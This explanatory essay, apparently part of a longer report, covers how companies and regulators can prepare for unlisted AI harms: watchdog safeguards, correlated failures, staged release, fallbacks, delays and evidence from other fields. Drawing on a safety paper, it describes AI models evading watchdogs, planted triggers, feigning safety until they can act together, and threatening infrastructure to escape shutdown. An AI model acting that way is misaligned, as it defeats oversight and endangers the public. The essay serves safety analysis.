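These cases can't show how often AI produces events nobody had listed, because they were chosen because they surprised people. Estimating that rate would require a full record of what has gone wrong.

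### Incident databases and risk repositories

Such records exist, but they are rough. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents. Its entry *Anthropic's Claude AI Uncovers Cryptographic Vulnerabilities, Raising Security Concerns* (2026) classed the July results on HAWK as a "hazard" because nobody had yet come to harm. A day later, the OECD's *AI System 'Mythos' Uncovers Vulnerabilities in Encryption Standards, Raising Security Concerns* (2026) recorded much the same findings again, together with unrelated cyberattacks on two companies. Anyone counting entries would count one discovery twice. If well-publicised events are more likely to appear twice, the share of familiar harms will look larger than it is.

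The MIT AI Risk Repository, which began in 2024, collects risks that people have described. It merges dozens of published lists and sorts their entries into seven domains, such as misinformation and malicious use, with 23 subdomains in the first version. Probably almost every recorded incident fits one of these, but mostly because the categories are so broad. For example, emergent misalignment fits well enough in the subdomain for AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human goals or values, even though the researchers in the survey didn't expect the result and the obvious check missed it.

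The categories are sometimes incomplete. MIT later added a 24th subdomain for risks from interactions between multiple AI agents, which covers Vaid's results. This suggests the first version had a gap, though a broad reading of one of the older subdomains could have included cheating agents.

A fairer test would fix a detailed list on a certain date and collect the incidents that happened afterwards. People who hadn't helped to write the list would then match each incident to an entry that gives the system, the trigger and the harm, or answer "none of these". If they could match 190 of 200 incidents, the unlisted share would be 5%. They would still have to measure the damage from the other ten, because one of them could have done more harm than the 190 together.

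## Whether preparing for unlisted harms works

Even if such a test showed that the company's list missed only 5% of incidents, the security team would still want some protection against them, which requires measures that work even when nobody has identified the hazard beforehand. For example, if the company keeps staff who can answer customers without the assistant, they can take over after a cyberattack, a faulty update or something nobody imagined.

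### Safeguards that fail separately

Engineers call a system fault-tolerant if it stays safe when one of its parts breaks. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), a paper on how developers can make a structured argument that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, applies this idea to AI. It uses the example of a brake cable that snaps too rarely to fail in testing, but will snap in some car once enough have been sold. Designers can give each wheel an independent brake, so that the driver can still stop unless all the brakes fail at once, and they can do this without knowing what will make a cable snap.

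The equivalent for AI is to have one model do the work while other models, called watchdogs, check it. Clymer and colleagues describe an arrangement in which three models would have to misbehave together to cause a catastrophe. They use "black swan" loosely, for any rare catastrophic failure, but their argument also covers failures with unlisted causes, as long as those causes affect only one model at a time.

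Suppose the company has three safeguards between its assistant and a serious harm, and each fails once in 100 times. If they fail independently, all three fail together once in a million times. Now suppose that some common cause also disables all three once in 1,000 times. For example, the same misleading sentence might fool all of them because their developers trained them on similar text. The joint failure rate is then

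c + (1 − c) × pⁿ

where c is the rate of the common cause, p is the rate at which each safeguard fails separately, and n is the number of safeguards.

| Number of safeguards | All fail, if independent | All fail, with the common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 91 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 909 |
| 3 | 1 in a million | 1 in 999 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 |

With the common cause present, the third safeguard adds little and the fourth adds almost nothing. The company would do better to halve the rate of the common cause, which would halve the joint failure rate.

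The company could easily overlook the common cause, though. The common cause raises each safeguard's own failure rate only from 1% to 1.1%, so testing them one at a time would be unlikely to reveal it. Even if the company tested all three together 1,000 times, it would have a 37% chance of never seeing them fail together. By the 3/n rule, it would need 3 million tests without a joint failure to support the figure of one in a million.

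Clymer and colleagues recognise this problem and divide the argument in two. Developers first measure how often models misbehave separately, and show that these lapses are unlikely to coincide. They then list the causes that could make several models misbehave at once, and show that each is unlikely. The paper's own list includes:

- watchdogs that make the same mistakes because they learned from similar data;
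- a strategy by which the working model gets past every watchdog;
- a jailbreak, meaning a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, that works on all the models at once;
- a trigger phrase that somebody planted during training;
- models that pretend to be safe until they can act together.

They call this list "illustrative, and likely incomplete". So although fault tolerance doesn't need a list of separate failures, it still needs a list of joint failures, which account for nearly all the remaining risk in the example. Clymer and colleagues think developers can make that list thorough only if conditions in real use don't differ drastically from those in testing.

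The company can still reduce joint failures it hasn't listed by choosing safeguards that work in different ways. A cleverly worded request may fool two watchdog models, but a refund cap in the payment software still applies because it doesn't depend on the wording.

### Weaknesses shared across AI systems

Using several AI suppliers may not give companies this kind of independence, though they often assume it does. In November 2026 the University of St. Gallen's *AI Resilience* (2026) announced a joint report with Zurich Insurance Group that questions this assumption. According to *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026), the report describes how losses can spread through concentration, where many organisations depend on the same provider, model or infrastructure and one disruption stops them all, or through correlation, where separate systems share data, design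 or decision logic and go wrong in similar ways even without a supplier outage.

Correlated errors are harder to spot. If two banks bought lending software from different firms and both programs rejected the same good borrowers, the banks could compare results and see nothing unusual. Zurich thinks such patterns might first appear in complaints, insurance claims or lawsuits at apparently unconnected companies.

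The report sorts AI risks into four zones, by how well people understand them and how widely losses could spread. The zones range from limited losses that existing insurance can in principle cover to systemic risks whose scale and causes people can hardly predict. The last zone comes closest to black swans, though it also includes harms people have named but can't measure.

Researchers based the framework on 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) points out that the study doesn't measure how often systemic AI failures happen or what they cost. Its example of a shared dependency is the faulty cybersecurity update that disabled about 8.5 million devices in 2024, which did not directly involve AI. The study therefore gives good reasons to look for common causes but doesn't provide a value for c in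 the formula.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Elliot Kim and colleagues, compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question had three equally likely wrong answers, models that erred independently would agree only a third of the time. This suggests that a second model catches fewer of the first model's errors than its own error rate implies, although the evidence comes from exam questions rather than catastrophes.

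Zurich recommends that companies trace their dependence on AI beyond their direct suppliers and limit what AI systems may do. Tracing extends the list of harms by revealing particular connections that could fail. The limits also apply to failures that nobody has traced.

### Staged release and withdrawal

A developer can also release a model to a few users first and expand in steps. Clymer and colleagues explain that this avoids a sudden jump from testing to full use and gives developers a chance to notice misbehaviour while it is still rare.

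Releasing an AI assistant in stages reduces the damage from an unlisted fault if recognising the fault takes a fixed amount of time, but not if it takes a fixed number of cases. Suppose a fault affects one in 5,000 answers and costs a customer $1,000 each time. If the assistant gives a million answers a day and complaints take a week to reach someone who understands them, the fault will have cost customers $1.4 million by then. With a release to only 1% of users, it would have cost them $14,000. Now suppose complaints arrive at once and someone recognises the pattern after 14 cases. A full release reaches 14 cases in under two hours and a 1% release takes a week, but the fault costs $14,000 either way.

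Preparing for unlisted harms does little about very rare failures. A month of use at 10,000 answers a day has only a 0.3% chance of revealing a fault that affects one answer in 100 million. Such preparation may also miss harms that appear only when many copies of a model interact. Clymer and colleagues warn that joint misbehaviour could be catastrophic without any warning signs, for example if AI systems behaved well until they could act together.

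When a developer does notice something, withdrawing the model can prevent a repeat. Clymer and colleagues consider a policy of shutting down every copy as soon as developers catch one serious attempt by an AI to cause a catastrophe. If attempts are independent, the chance that one succeeds before developers catch any is

P(success) / [P(success) + P(caught)]

where both probabilities refer to a single attempt. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a 30% chance of detection, the result is about 3%. If the developers merely blocked the attempts they caught and kept the system running, 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of including a success.

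Withdrawal works whatever the AI was attempting, but only if someone recognises the attempt. The assumption that attempts are independent is also optimistic. Clymer and colleagues note that an AI whose failed attempt goes unnoticed may learn about the safeguards and do better next time.

Developers also need to be able to shut a model down without causing great damage, which may not be possible if hospitals, electricity grids and food suppliers come to depend on it. Clymer and colleagues imagine AI systems exploiting this dependence by threatening to disable infrastructure unless developers help them escape. A hospital that can manage without the model therefore protects itself and makes it easier for the developer to switch the model off.

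### Fallbacks and financial reserves

A fallback replaces what the AI was doing, so people can design it without knowing why the AI will stop. Suppose a hospital group uses AI to find beds for 200 patients a day, and its staff could place 120 a day by hand. If the AI failed for three days, 240 patients would be left without a bed, compared with 600 if nobody could do the work by hand. The group has to pay for the extra staff even when the AI is working, and those staff need regular practice to stay fast enough.

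A fallback helps little if people don't notice that they need it. Staff can easily see when an AI system has stopped, but one that assigns patients to the wrong wards may look normal for days. Zurich recommends testing whether staff can override the AI's decisions as well as whether they can manage without it.

Financial reserves are even less specific. A company with $500 million in reserve can pay for any loss up to that amount, whatever caused it. But money can't undo deaths, and a reserve that looks ample for independent losses can be far too small when one cause produces many losses at once. An insurer with 1,000 clients, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $10 million claim, expects to pay $100 million a year. If the claims are independent, a reserve of $200 million will be enough in more than 99.8% of years. If they all come from a single flaw that has a 1% yearly chance of hitting every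 client at once, the average cost is still $100 million a year, but the insurer owes $10 billion in a year when it happens.

This gives insurers a reason to worry about shared weaknesses. *AI risks could push insurers to their limits* (2026) describes the Zurich and St. Gallen study, which explains why AI risks are becoming harder for insurers to price. The study treats rising premiums, lower limits on cover and new exclusions as possible signs that a risk is becoming unmanageable. Cueto reports that it also suggests public-private schemes for especially large losses, like those some countries have for terrorism and natural disasters. Such schemes can spread the cost over more people but don't remove it.

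### Delay as a measure

Delay gives people time to inspect a system before taking the next step. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay at the company and proposed that the law require other delays. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the announcement as a follow-up to his September call for slower AI development.

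Anthropic postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the delay was mainly to allow time to bring the model's alignment and the security of its weights up to a higher standard before training the next generation of models. He wrote that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay.

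In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" but argues that developers need to slow down enough to get through a dangerous period safely. He proposes a waiting period for any frontier model significantly more capable than earlier ones. For perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, the developer could not use the model to improve the capabilities of future models, and a qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. This is meant to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment.

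The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the effects of these measures. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives its median estimates:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

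These estimates are very uncertain. The 14-day figures apply only if the wait continues throughout the period of rapid AI progress. Lifland generously assumes that the longer wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model.

The six-week training delay has a much smaller effect: the group estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though Lifland thinks the figure is slightly higher. The delay affects one training run while other research continues, but a waiting period keeps the new model out of that research. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right, because Amodei compares the delay with a competitor's lead, while Lifland estimates when dangerous capabilities will arrive.

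Finding unlisted harms is not a stated aim of the training delay or the waiting period, though both could help. Lifland's figures don't show how much, because they estimate when capabilities will arrive, not what inspectors would find in the meantime. Suppose a team of inspectors would take 200 days on average to find an unlisted fault in a model, with the same chance of success each day. The team would have a 7% chance of finding it in 14 days, 26% in 60 days and 36% in 90 days. If a team ten times as large found faults ten times as fast, its chance in 14 days would be 50%, so a short wait with intensive inspection can reveal more than a long wait with little inspection.

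Securing a model's weights can also protect against unlisted harms, since a thief who can't obtain the model can't use it for anything. But it doesn't prevent harm from the developer's own use of the model or from paying customers.

### Kolt's principles of preparedness

Governments can also try to prepare for harms they can't name. In *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024), the legal scholar Noam Kolt proposes five principles of "algorithmic preparedness". He uses "black swan" loosely, for large harms to society that are hard to predict, including some that experts have described in detail. His principles therefore include both measures that apply to unlisted harms and measures that only add harms to the list.

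| Principle | What Kolt proposes | Effect on unlisted harms |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipation | Monitor advanced AI, require disclosure and protect whistleblowers | Extends the list |
| Diversification | Use varied rules that don't all fail together, under several regulators | Can limit harms nobody has listed |
| Scalability | Automate audits so that oversight keeps up with AI | Helps other measures keep working as AI spreads |
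| Experimentation | Try new rules and measure how well they work | Mostly extends the list, but can also test general safeguards |
| Recalibrating risk | Give worst-case outcomes more weight against costs | Covers outcomes that somebody can describe |

Diversification is meant to keep regulation working when one part of it fails. Kolt wants rules at several points in the supply chain, such as customer checks by chip makers and cloud providers, incentives for developers to spend more on safety, and limits on what users can do with a model. If a new kind of misuse gets past the developer's safeguards, a cloud provider might still notice it. He also favours competition between regulators, or between private auditors whom regulators oversee, because a single regulator's mistake would affect everyone.

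The principles can conflict. Kolt argues that human oversight is too slow and expensive to keep up with AI, so regulators need automated tools. But if auditors and developers all use the same few models, more automation would raise the rate of shared failures, because a flaw in one model could both cause a failure and hide it from the auditor.

Kolt draws on maximin for the last principle, partly because the most important benefits and costs of regulating AI are probably "unknown unknowns". Maximin is a poor fit for these because it covers only listed outcomes, which makes it more useful for grey swans.

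The risk specialist Markus Krebsz also includes a resilience layer in his framework for managing AI risk. A tested fallback in that layer can limit an unlisted harm, but another scenario workshop can only add harms to the list. Krebsz sells training in the framework, so companies should look for evidence that it works from people who don't profit from it.

### Evidence from nuclear power, banking and pandemics

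The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear accident of 2011 shows how a common cause can disable several backups. The earthquake cut off outside power, and emergency diesel generators started as planned. The tsunami then flooded generators or the electrical equipment that connected them to the reactors. One generator at unit 6 kept working, and operators used it to cool both unit 5 and unit 6. It was cooled by air instead of seawater and stood on higher ground. These differences helped, although nobody had chosen the design as a defence against that particular wave.

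In 2012 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered plants to prepare for losing power and normal cooling after an external event worse than their designers had planned for. The industry responded with FLEX, a stock of portable pumps, generators and hoses that workers can connect in different ways. Two national depots, in Memphis and Phoenix, hold more equipment and can deliver it to any plant within 24 hours. FLEX is planned around what a reactor needs, such as power and cooling, so planners don't have to predict which event will disrupt the supply.

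There is less evidence about how well the portable equipment would work in a disaster. When a storm cut off outside power to the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa in August 2020, its permanent diesel generators started, so the plant did not have to rely on FLEX. Drills can show that workers can connect a pump in time, but not that they could do it after an earthquake with the roads flooded.

Banking has a longer record of preparing for unlisted harms. After the 2008 financial crisis, international rules raised the minimum for a bank's highest-quality capital from 2% to 4.5% of its risk-weighted assets and added a buffer of 2.5%, for a total of 7%. This capital absorbs losses from any cause, so a bank that holds 7% can survive a loss more than three times as large as a bank that holds 2% can.

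In *Bank Capital Redux* (2021), Òscar Jordà and colleagues examined banks in 17 advanced economies since 1870. They found that more capital did not make a financial crisis less likely, but countries with better-capitalised banks recovered faster after one. This is the best evidence here for a general reserve, because it covers many crises with different causes, though it supports using reserves to recover from a crisis rather than to prevent one. It doesn't prove that the capital caused the faster recovery, since countries with well-capitalised banks may have differed in other ways.

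More recent tests are harder to interpret. Large banks came through the pandemic in 2020 with their capital largely intact, but governments and central banks were also giving borrowers and markets enormous support. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 although its official capital ratio was well above the minimum. Rising interest rates had reduced the value of its bonds, and the ratio left out much of that loss. Customers then withdrew $42 billion in a single day, and capital, which absorbs losses, does little to protect a bank from running out of cash.

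The evidence on pandemics is the most discouraging. In 2019 the Global Health Security Index scored 195 countries on how well they could prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States came first, with 83.5 out of 100, and then had one of the highest COVID-19 death rates among rich countries. A 2022 Lancet study of 177 countries by the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and infection rates or, after adjusting for age and other factors, the share of infected people who died. Countries where people trusted the government and one another tended to have fewer infections.

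A later analysis by Ledesma and colleagues in BMJ Global Health (2023) was more favourable. After adjusting for unreported deaths and the age of each population, it found that countries with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths, though the United States remained an exception. Some of the researchers had worked on the index, but the adjustments are reasonable, because countries with good laboratories and older populations would otherwise appear to have done worse than they did. The two studies also measured different outcomes. Together they give weak support for preparedness scores and good reason not to judge preparedness by written plans alone. A country can have laboratories and a plan and still fail to use them or to persuade people to cooperate.

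None of these cases directly tests preparation for black swans, because people had listed power failures, bank losses and pandemics long before these events. The nuclear and banking cases are still relevant because the measures protected a function or absorbed a loss without depending on a particular cause. Those measures would not help against a new kind of harm that left power, cooling and bank balances untouched.

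### What preparation costs

The US nuclear industry says it spent about $4 billion on safety improvements after Fukushima, or roughly $40 million per reactor, though not all of this paid for FLEX. Banks say higher capital requirements make loans more expensive. A fallback team at the company with the AI assistant would cost money every year, even if the assistant never failed.

Extra safeguards also interfere with normal work. Suppose each of three safeguards wrongly blocks 1% of harmless answers. If their mistakes are independent, together they block almost 3%, or about 29,700 of a million harmless answers a day. If they tend to block the same harmless answers, there are fewer false alarms, but they are also more likely to miss the same dangers, so the company can't expect the full protection of independent safeguards.

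The main drawback of delay is that benefits arrive later, although Amodei's proposed wait would not by itself stop a company from releasing a medical model to doctors. A company that waits alone may also fall behind less careful competitors. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, which would probably require international agreement because the US lead over China is much shorter than that. Kolt adds that regulation can reduce safety by slowing research that would make AI safer.

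These costs make general safeguards that have other uses more attractive. Staff who can replace the assistant during an unlisted disaster can also do so during an ordinary outage, which is a white swan, so the company may recover much of their cost even if no disaster happens. If a vault is useful only after a catastrophe, the company gets nothing for its cost unless one happens.

### Proving that a safeguard worked

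If nothing goes wrong, a safeguard may have prevented a disaster, or there may have been no disaster to prevent. Years without a disaster are therefore weak evidence that the safeguard works. Suppose a safeguard, if it works, halves a company's yearly chance of disaster from 2% to 1%. Twenty years without a disaster would raise the odds that it works by a factor of only about 1.2.

Comparing many companies is faster. If 500 firms use the safeguard and 500 don't, there should be roughly 50 disasters in the first group and 100 in the second over ten years. But careful firms are more likely to adopt safeguards, and they might have had fewer disasters anyway. Assigning the safeguard at random would deal with this problem. Kolt suggests random assignment for one policy experiment, on rewards for people who find flaws in AI systems. The method can't be used for a disaster that would affect every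 firm, because there would be no unaffected group for comparison.

A drill tests a safeguard without waiting for a disaster. The company could switch off its assistant without warning for an afternoon and see whether staff keep up with customers. The company doesn't need to know why the assistant might fail to run this test. However, even after 20 successful drills in a row, the safeguard's failure rate could still be up to 14%, at 95% confidence. Staff who cope with an afternoon's outage may also not cope with a month-long one that affects their suppliers too.

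Regulators can test the search for unlisted harms in a similar way. Kolt proposes inserting vulnerabilities into AI systems to see whether the people looking for flaws catch them. If a regulator planted 40 flaws of kinds the searchers had never been told about, and the searchers found 24, their success rate on unlisted flaws would be 60%. The rate could be much lower for flaws that the regulator hadn't thought of either.
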